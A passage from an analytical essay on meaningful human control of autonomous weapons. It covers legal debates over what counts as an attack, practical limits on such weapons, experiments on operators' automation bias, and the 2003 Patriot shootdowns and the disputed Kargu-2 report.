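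In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's blog, Merel Ekelhof (2018) follows an F-16 pilot through these stages. The research behind it included interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The pilot has to bomb a military compound on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommendation to use satellite-guided bombs.

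To *find* the target, the pilot flies to the zone from which the bombs can reach it. *Fixing* it normally means confirming that it is the right one, but the pilot cannot see through the cloud and relies on the aircraft's systems and the checks at headquarters. The compound does not move, so there is little to *track*. Lawyers and intelligence staff did the legal work of the *target* stage before take-off. To *engage*, the pilot presses a switch at the moment the computer suggests, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot may not see enough to *assess* the damage, in which case others have to gather more information later.

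This pilot never collects intelligence about the compound or analyses the law. In dynamic targeting, a pilot may even attack a target without knowing what kind it is.

### Ekelhof's argument and the reply to it

The pilot looks uncomfortably like the guard, because both press a button when a computer suggests it. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful human control, and better to ask whether the armed forces as an organisation control the critical decisions, most of which other people made earlier. Ekelhof calls this *distributed control*. Anyone who looks only at the moment of firing will miss most of it, and a treaty based on that misunderstanding could weaken existing law. The paper concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do.

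Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* looks back further still, to the weapon's designers and the planner of the campaign. Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer". An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law counts all the structures people create to manage war as human control.

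Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, agree that many people share control, but they object to treating every phase, from early research to the review after an attack, as equally important. Decisions at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute" for control when someone uses the weapon, because whether an attack is lawful depends on its circumstances. For example, a lawyer who approves attacks on a model of army truck does not know that one of the trucks will be parked in a market two days later.

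The F-16 example supports this reply more than it seems to. Staff approved that particular compound and estimated the harm to the people around it. If they learn that prisoners have arrived there, they can radio the pilot at any time before the bomb falls. For the truck-hunting quadcopter, staff approve only a type of truck, and nobody checks the particular truck it hits. Ekelhof is right that the pilot's ignorance matters little, but that is because somebody else made a decision about the target, and an autonomous weapon removes that decision.

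Distributed control is still a useful idea for an investigator, who should question the planners as well as the operator. Ekelhof also accepts that meaningful human control could help set the threshold for acceptable conduct, if people look for it throughout the process.

### One attack or many

Most of the relevant duties in international humanitarian law apply to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary" without setting a maximum size. The campaign group Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over *individual* attacks.

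Article 36 (2016) accepts that one attack can include several explosions and several targets. But as Article 36 (2015) told diplomats in Geneva, an attack needs limits, because otherwise the commander cannot gather the information needed to judge it. Without limits, one launch could begin a week-long search of a whole province.

Suppose a commander plans to have a large number of quadcopters search for army trucks for a week, and expects them to destroy thirty. One of the trucks is in a crowded market, where the blast would kill twelve shoppers. If each strike is a separate attack, the proportionality rule requires the commander to weigh twelve deaths against one truck, and the market strike is almost certainly unlawful. If the whole week is one attack, the same rule requires weighing those deaths against thirty trucks, and the commander may decide that they are not excessive. Article 36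 fears that autonomous weapons will encourage armies to define an attack this broadly, and that legal reviews of new weapons would not stop them, because the reviewers would be using the same broad definition.

Armies already have some basis for reading "attack" broadly. Britain, France, Germany and several other states say that the military advantage must be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for related strikes, such as those by loitering munitions on several radars in one air-defence system. It adds that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that unrelated strikes count separately. Strikes on the trucks fall somewhere between these two cases. A commander could call a supply line a single objective, like an air-defence system, but that argument is weaker if the trucks serve different units across a province.

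Lawyers also disagree about when an attack begins. Some say it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues share the ICRC's view that it begins at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is "directly endangered" from then on. The phrase comes from a 1982 survey about mines by a society of military lawyers.

Jonathan Kwik, who combined earlier definitions of control into five elements, has also proposed a way to count attacks. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) illustrates it with a commander who activates an autonomous weapon twice in one day. At noon the weapon fires seven shots at a platoon's four tanks, and at three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding the main routes of a city. There are thirteen attacks if each shot counts as one, eight if each target does, and two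 if each activation does. Kwik counts five, based on how close the strikes are in time and space. The institute leaves the explanation to his full article, but presumably the platoon's tanks count as one attack because they were together, and the four tanks on separate routes count as one each.

This is a sensible compromise. Requiring a new legal assessment before each shot would make autonomous weapons almost unusable, but counting each activation as a single attack would let commanders make that attack as large as they liked. However, the commander must make the assessment before launch, and may not know then whether the enemy's tanks will be together or kilometres apart. The commander can still keep the attack small by limiting the weapon in advance.

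### Five practical limits

McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention* points out that the law of war contains very little about how people must control their weapons. Lawyers therefore have to infer any limits from the duties of those who plan and carry out attacks. Boulanin and colleagues did this with the help of a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts worked through hypothetical attacks on land, at sea and in the air. Some thought better technology would eventually reduce the need for human control, while others thought the law would always require people to make the judgments. Both groups agreed that users must at least control the weapon's settings and its surroundings and be able to interact with it during an attack, but no single combination of measures suited every case.

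The safest *type of target* is one whose legal status will not change while the weapon is searching, which is why the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature. Such targets are also easier to tell apart from civilian objects. For example, a weapon that listens for the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. Boulanin and colleagues also suggest narrowing the target profile and programming the weapon to avoid certain places, such as schools and hospitals, though avoiding places gives less protection to things that move, such as ambulances.

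A limit on *duration* keeps the commander's information from going out of date. Civilians may enter the area, soldiers may surrender, or the commander may no longer want the attack. The longer a weapon runs, the tighter its other limits need to be.

A limit on area reduces how much the commander needs to know. According to Article 36, a larger area always means less control if the surroundings are equally complex, but a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land. A treaty with one maximum area for all weapons would therefore be too strict at sea or too lax in a city. Armies can also simplify the surroundings by keeping civilian ships and aircraft out of a zone or putting up fences and warning signs on land. However, fences and signs around minefields did not protect civilians well enough.

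A limit on the *number of engagements* caps how many times the weapon can attack after a single human decision. The ICRC wants a treaty to include one, and cites the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as a precedent for a numerical limit. The convention bans weapons that scatter small bombs over an area, but exempts some with fewer than ten. To be exempt, each bomb must be designed to detect and attack a single object, and must be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

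The last limit is a *means to deactivate* the weapon. The ICRC wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, or the weapon to destroy or disable itself where this is not feasible. The 1907 convention on sea mines already required some mines to become harmless once the people who laid them had lost control of them. An operator can pay less attention while the weapon is flying to the search area and more once it is armed and searching. But the enemy may jam the operator's link to the weapon at any point, so the commander should choose the other four limits assuming the link will fail.

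### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how much these limits matter. Suppose a commander sends a batch of truck-hunting quadcopters over countryside with 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre that look like the army truck, and the quadcopters have a 2% chance of attacking each one. The expected number of mistaken attacks is then 0.02 × 0.5 × the area in square kilometres.

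A strip one kilometre wide along ten kilometres of road has an area of ten square kilometres, so the commander should expect 0.1 mistaken attacks, or one for every ten such missions. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−expected number), where e is about 2.718.

| Area searched | Expected mistaken attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 0.1 | 10% |
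| 50 km² | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100 km² | 1 | 63% |
| 400 km² | 4 | 98% |

The software spares 98 of every 100 lookalikes in every row. A buyer therefore learns little about the risk to civilians from a manufacturer's accuracy figure without also knowing the size of the area and how many similar vehicles are in it. If the army could keep nine-tenths of civilian vehicles off the road, the chance of a mistake over ten square kilometres would fall from 10% to 1%.

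The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. A search of 400 square kilometres clearly meets that description. A search of ten square kilometres is debatable, because the law sets no percentage. Boulanin and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects, but lawyers could disagree about whether a 90% chance of no mistakes meets that standard.

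We can treat time the same way. Suppose that about once every ten hours, something happens that would change the commander's judgment, such as a truce or a column of refugees turning onto the road. At that rate of 0.1 events an hour, the chance that a check made before launch still holds after t hours is e^(−0.1t). That is 95% after half an hour, 55% after six hours and less than 1% after two days.

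A check is also likely to go out of date sooner when it covers a larger area. If the rate of 0.1 an hour applies to ten square kilometres, and such events are equally common everywhere, there will be an average of four an hour across 400 square kilometres. The chance that the check still holds for the whole area after half an hour is then 14%. A commander who wants to search a larger area should therefore accept a shorter flight.

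Suppose that the quadcopters searching 400 square kilometres would also attack six real army trucks on average, which makes ten attacks in all. If the commander caps engagements at two, the expected number of mistaken attacks falls from 4 to about 0.8, and the chance of at least one falls from 98% to about 64%. But four attacks in ten still hit civilian vehicles, and most of the army's trucks escape attack. If those trucks have already left the area, there is a 91% chance that both permitted attacks will hit civilian vehicles. Over ten square kilometres the cap makes little difference, because the chance of two or more mistakes is only about 0.5% even without it.

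Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the software takes one white aid lorry for an army truck, it will probably make the same mistake with the next nine in the convoy. The average number of mistakes might be the same, but they would be clustered, with none on many missions and a large number on a few. The 2% could also be much too low if it came from a test range, since an enemy may disguise army trucks as civilian ones or park the two side by side. Civilian vehicles also move, so more would pass through the area in six hours than in half an hour.

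The calculation also counts vehicles instead of people, so if a quadcopter destroys an army truck in a crowded market and kills a dozen shoppers, the strike does not count as a mistake. The figures don't show how often a pilot or an artillery crew would hit the wrong truck on the same road, and a commander needs that comparison to choose a suitable weapon.

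## Testing whether a human operator is in control

A commander who limits a weapon's area and flight time also limits how many mistakes it can make. When software asks permission for each attack, the operator has to catch the remaining mistakes, and an army can test how many they catch. To test the guard at the border post, an examiner could show footage of farmers with rakes, each in a red box, and count how many the guard rejects as targets. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

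The examiner would also have to count the real soldiers the guard rejects, because a guard who never pressed the button would spare every farmer. Then the examiner should repeat the test with less time, more boxes and a guard who has been awake all night, and ask whether the guard feels responsible for the results. Researchers have tried parts of this test, at first mostly with students and online volunteers, and more recently with cadets and serving personnel.

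### People who reversed their own decisions

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played the part of a drone operator. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

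When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision to kill or spare in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance. In an online version with 423 people, participants reversed 67.3% of identifications and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's human appearance hardly mattered, since people still changed their minds 65.1% of the time when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box.

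It was reasonable for participants to give way to the robot. They rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100 on average, and those online thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Participants also got no feedback on their accuracy, so they had little chance to learn that the robot was useless. The result therefore applies best to operators like the guard, who cannot check a proposal and may never learn whether it was right. Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real target identification, and want researchers to repeat the work with military and police personnel.

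Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most likely to over-trust a machine, a tendency called automation bias. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from software or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject advice because it came from software (*algorithm aversion*). Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew most. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, giving operators a one-afternoon introduction to AI might make them worse at catching errors.

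### Cadets and serving soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. Most then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

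On the easier rounds, participants could see enough to check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which its advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI did not count as switching, so the 8.3% figure does not mean that cadets caught the other 91.7% of the AI's errors.

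Still, these people deferred far less often than Holbrook's participants. The two experiments measured this differently, but the gap is probably partly because Holbrook's participants had only a memory to weigh against the robot's opinion, while the cadets had an aircraft's shape and a guide. If so, a better picture might help the guard more than a better attitude to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and they conclude that people distrust good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The cadets' figure seems too high, because the AI was right in only about half the trials, so they would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and kept it.

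Distrust of correct advice can kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the Aegis system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Australian officer cadets seem to have paid little attention to the software. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 54 cadets watch video clips of about 20 seconds and decide whether to fire a remote gun at a person carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some clips had a correct label on the screen, some a wrong one and some none. The labels had no significant effect, so the researchers blurred the footage and tested 27 other cadets, but again found no significant effect. In the blurred clips, cadets were right 72.2% of the time with wrong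 labels and 69.4% with correct ones, a difference presumably due to chance.

The software's wrong labels did not mislead the cadets much, but its correct labels did not noticeably help them either, and they needed help. The researchers estimate that a cadet who saw clear footage of a person in military clothing, with a wrong label, had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the person held a rifle and a 32% chance if the person held an oddly shaped camera. Cadets also remained confident when they were wrong, so asking operators whether they are sure is a poor way to find their errors. The experiments had so few participants, particularly in the blurred version, that they could easily have missed a modest effect of the labels.

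*Black Box Warfare* (2026) has by far the largest of these military samples. For the study, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, as Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing, though he also warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

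That criticism is fair, and these results make it hard to argue that soldiers will always approve whatever a machine proposes. But officers who approve fewer of the software's targets may still fail to reject the bad ones. Comparing software with human advice can also hide a problem, because officers who trusted their colleagues too much and software slightly less would appear averse to algorithms while still approving bad targets from both.

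To learn what percentage of errors its crews will miss, an army has to test those crews on the system they will use. Simulated strikes in a laboratory cannot measure this, because participants know that nobody will die, do the task for minutes instead of months, and have not spent a year watching the same software get things right. Laboratory experiments are better for finding out which conditions, such as poor evidence, make people defer to the software, and whether one screen works better than another.

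### What a reviewer does to 1,000 proposals

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 20 wrong targets through, and one who catches 20% lets 80 through. The table also includes invented rates at which reviewers reject valid targets.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets caught | Valid targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Valid targets lost | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
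|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 2.3% |
| Trusting | 20% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 8.2% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 40% | 20 | 360 | 3.6% |
| Random | 20% | 20% | 80 | 180 | 10% |

The random reviewer rejects one proposal in five without looking. Those 200 rejections don't prove human control, because the approved targets are no better than the software's original list. Only a test that includes known errors can distinguish this reviewer from the careful one.

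Replacing the trusting reviewer with the careful one prevents 60 wrong attacks and loses 36 valid targets. How bad that loss is depends on the target. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war doesn't oblige an army to attack every lawful target. An army can often look again at a rejected supply truck the next day, but a ship's crew that rejects a genuine incoming missile has no second chance to intercept it.

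Better software does not necessarily reduce the number of wrong attacks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80 of the software's 100 errors, so 20 wrong targets get through. If an upgrade halves the errors to 50, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only half of them, 25 get through. The reviewer must still catch at least 60% for the upgrade to do no harm. An army should therefore repeat the test after every major improvement, even though it will probably feel the least need to do so then.

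### Time, workload and fatigue

Software can propose targets faster than people can check them. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty in a day. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift without breaks would have just under ten minutes to check each of those fifty targets, and less than a minute for each if the system generated five hundred a day.

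How long a person needs to make a judgment depends on the task. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes earlier research in which people comparing two faces without a deadline usually answered in five or six seconds. In one of those earlier experiments, accuracy was about 60% when the faces appeared for a fifth of a second and near 90% when they appeared for two seconds. The paper's own experimental work found that time pressure makes people rely more on automated matching. Hurried operators are therefore likely to rely more on the software when their own judgment is worse.

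A few seconds may be enough to compare two faces, but someone reviewing a target may also have to find out who else is in the building. A treaty could hardly set one minimum review time for both tasks. An army could find a minimum for each system by giving reviewers more and more time until they stopped catching additional errors.

Reading a machine's advice also takes time. In a laboratory task in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people gave correct answers fastest with no aid, a little more slowly with a reliable one and slowest with an unreliable one. The task did not involve targeting, but it suggests comparing how quickly operators approve proposals with how quickly they can judge the same pictures unaided. An operator who approves proposals faster than that is probably not examining them.

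Tired operators may perform well while becoming worse at judging their own performance. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, kept 36 active-duty US personnel awake for more than 24 hours. All had formal training in searching sonar images for seabed threats. They did one session without help while alert, then three with software that highlighted possible targets, sometimes wrongly. Their accuracy with the software stayed stable as they tired, but they trusted the software less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

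That last effect matters because the navy uses operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a threat. The stable accuracy is only limited reassurance because nobody did a tired session without the software, so it is unclear whether the highlighting protected them. Trust may have fallen because operators repeatedly saw the software make mistakes, rather than because they lacked sleep.

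### Moral judgment and the sense of responsibility

An examiner can mark an aircraft identification right or wrong, but has no answer key for a judgment about proportionality. The examiner can still check whether people stick to their judgment when the advice they receive changes.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, ran a similar study with 62 US military cadets. For three months, 41 of them worked on command exercises with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then had to choose among five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill six million people, to sacrificing the civilians to save the soldiers, which would kill four million.

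After the cadets had chosen, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice (20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those thirty changed again. About half of the thirty returned to their original choice.

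It's hard to say how much the advice caused the cadets' changes of mind, because Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group that answered three times without advice, and people sometimes change their minds simply because they are asked again. A responsible commander should also change their mind after hearing a good argument. But most of these cadets followed whichever consideration they had heard last, which is worrying. Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers present competing values together, so that an operator sees the military advantage and the civilian harm at the same time.

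Researchers usually measure responsibility by asking people how much of it they feel. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw an automated system and rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale. Their ratings depended strongly on how many actions they could choose from. An army could therefore change how responsible an operator feels by adding or removing buttons, without giving the operator any more information about the person being targeted.

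*Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment by Petersen and Almor on harm caused by AI systems. People assigned responsibility differently depending on whether they read that "Dr. AI advised" something or that someone had used an AI system to advise. The wording had less effect on people familiar with such systems. An army that wants its operators to accept responsibility should probably avoid writing in training manuals that the software "decides".

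An operator's sense of responsibility is weak evidence of control. A guard may feel terrible about the death of a farmer who was impossible to recognise in the picture, and a careless officer may feel nothing about a death that one phone call would have prevented. Measuring this feeling is useful mainly because operators who think the machine is responsible have less reason to check its proposals.

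### Which remedies work

Training is the first remedy armies turn to, and the West Point cadets' results are encouraging. But Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to training at random. The cadets had chosen a military career and passed selective admissions, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the civilians did. They were also better at the task from the start, with 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for the civilians, although their advantage in resisting wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A much better test of training would be to give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets, then test the whole group.

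*Displayed confidence* affects how much people rely on a machine, which is useful only if the display is accurate. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from the extensively tested advisers and 4.6% from the others, while civilians hardly distinguished between them. The advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the descriptions were no guide to accuracy, although Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that their trust was well calibrated. A supplier could mislead cadets in the same way by exaggerating how thoroughly it had tested a product. A confidence figure for each target might work better, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest including such figures in future experiments.

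When Shereshevsky and his colleagues gave Israeli personnel more detailed information, they became as willing to approve the software's targets as those of human officers. According to the abstract, they also evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. Greater willingness to approve the software's targets is an improvement if the software is usually right, but it is dangerous if the extra detail merely makes wrong targets look convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that the best designs make people verify the output for themselves. They also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

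Forced delay is one of several ways to make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced over-trust by making people think first when planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only on request. Their own results give some reason for doubt, because their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. A delay helps an operator who has something else to check, such as a second camera, but the guard would spend the extra ten seconds looking at the same coarse picture.

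An *independent second review* looks best in calculations that assume the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If two careful reviewers from the table must both approve each target, only 4 of the 100 wrong targets get through, though the army loses about 88 valid ones instead of the 45 it loses with one reviewer. Two trusting reviewers still let 64 wrong targets through, so one careful reviewer stops more of them than two trusting ones. But two guards who watch the same coarse picture will tend to mistake the same farmers for valid targets, so the second guard adds little protection.

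The second reviewer should also decide before learning what the first one thought. Tossell's cadets changed their minds as readily for a human assistant as for a robot, so a colleague's approval may be as hard to resist as a machine's. An army can test this arrangement in the same way as the others, by planting known errors among the proposals and counting how many both reviewers approve. It could continue the test during a war, provided that approving a planted target cannot launch an attack on it.

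## Judging weapons already used in war

After a real attack, an investigator has to establish which targets were wrong and then reconstruct what the operator saw. In a test with planted errors, the examiner already knows which targets are wrong. Four questions help in every case: what the person knew, what that person could still change, how much time there was, and who answered for the result. Official inquiries answer most of them for the American Patriot missiles that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. For newer weapons, the evidence comes from a UN panel, anonymous officers, soldiers at the front and manufacturers, and some of the questions have no public answer.

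### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In a Patriot battery, a radar tracks objects in the sky, a computer classifies them, and two operators watch the results as symbols on a screen. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

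In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They launched a missile that hit a British Tornado returning to base and killed its two crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

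The Patriot crew knew little about the Tornado beyond its symbol on the screen. Programmers had made the computer's criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched those criteria. The aircraft should have replied to a coded radio query, but its transponder had a fault that the airmen didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

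The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the board thought, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board also listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. In the board's account, the crew launched the missile.

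Commanders then wanted a further check before each launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, interference produced a false missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired a missile, which searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

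Control failed more completely here than in the Tornado case. A person gave a deliberate order, which a treaty might count as human control, but the order had an effect the person did not intend.

US Central Command published a different version, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and each became more confident because the others agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch. If this account is right, three posts gave hardly more protection than one. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootings and found often too little data to establish the exact causes.

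Nobody was punished for either shooting. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado. In the second case, Hawley reports that an army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, but Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. The people who wrote the criteria, shortened the training and sent a battery to war without its radios arguably deserved more of the blame, but each had contributed only partly to what happened.

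The Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully. Two of their eleven engagements were therefore mistakes, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down only about one in 20,000. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very rare misclassification can account for a large share of the engagements.

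This case has the best evidence. The British board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witnesses from both countries. It probably helped that the dead were allies, since an army has less reason to share its records with an enemy.

### What air defence has made normal

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts think that armed forces have gradually lowered the level of human control they consider acceptable. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems and examines four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As engineers automated more tasks, operators moved in small steps from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. Bode and Watts argue that decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role is appropriate, while diplomats in Geneva are still discussing what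 that role should be.

Hawley's experience supports them. American rules had long required "positive human control" of systems like the Patriot, but nobody clearly defined it, and officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the army used less experienced crews and trained them less. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army conceded that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper. A member of the investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that happened.

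The Patriot operators of 2003 apparently did not understand their system well enough. This is awkward for Horowitz and Scharre, who built their definition of control to fit weapons such as missile defences, and for Article 36, which trusts the operators of systems like Aegis to understand them. A drafter therefore can't treat a weapon's long service as proof that people control it.

Bode and Watts require that, during an attack, the operator understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. They also want the operator to be able to abort the attack. The operators who shot down the Tornado could hold their fire but did not meet the other three requirements.

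The same conditions explain a case where automation may have mattered less. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not get through to their superiors. Bode and Watts suspect the crew was using the system manually, because an airliner's flight should not have matched the software's profile of a cruise missile.

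Bode and Watts looked closely only at systems that had failed, so their cases can't show how often operators do have control. After the second Patriot shooting, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and it still had to authorise every Patriot shot when Hawley wrote in 2017. Crews also learned to question the computer's classifications, although their training hardly got longer.

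A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the stricter rule took the Patriot out of the fight. Hawley still favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators. In Hawley's account, the mistake was to operate among many friendly aircraft in a mode adapted from a system for nuclear war. This supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's view that no single level of control suits every weapon, and suggests that the level should also change with the surroundings.

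### Why the Kargu-2 report proves little

In 2021 newspapers reported that a drone might have hunted people by itself for the first time. They relied on a few sentences by a UN panel of experts investigating the war in Libya. Rešlová reproduces these sentences in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, along with the reactions of several specialists. The panel described an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020 by forces of the UN-backed government. It said that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

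The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon hit anybody. A weapon that can attack without a link to an operator may still have had one that day, and "remotely engaged" could describe a drone with a pilot. The panel mentioned "significant casualties", but that sentence seems to be about the other side's air-defence systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

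The manufacturer's claims are little help because they conflict. STM advertised the Kargu-2's onboard machine learning as effective against vehicles and people, but after the panel's report it denied that the drone could attack autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities to customers and to play them down during a scandal. Turkish military sources quoted in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) confirmed that the Kargu-2 had flown in Libya but denied that anyone let it choose targets. The panel's sources were confidential, as TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* points out, so outsiders cannot check them.

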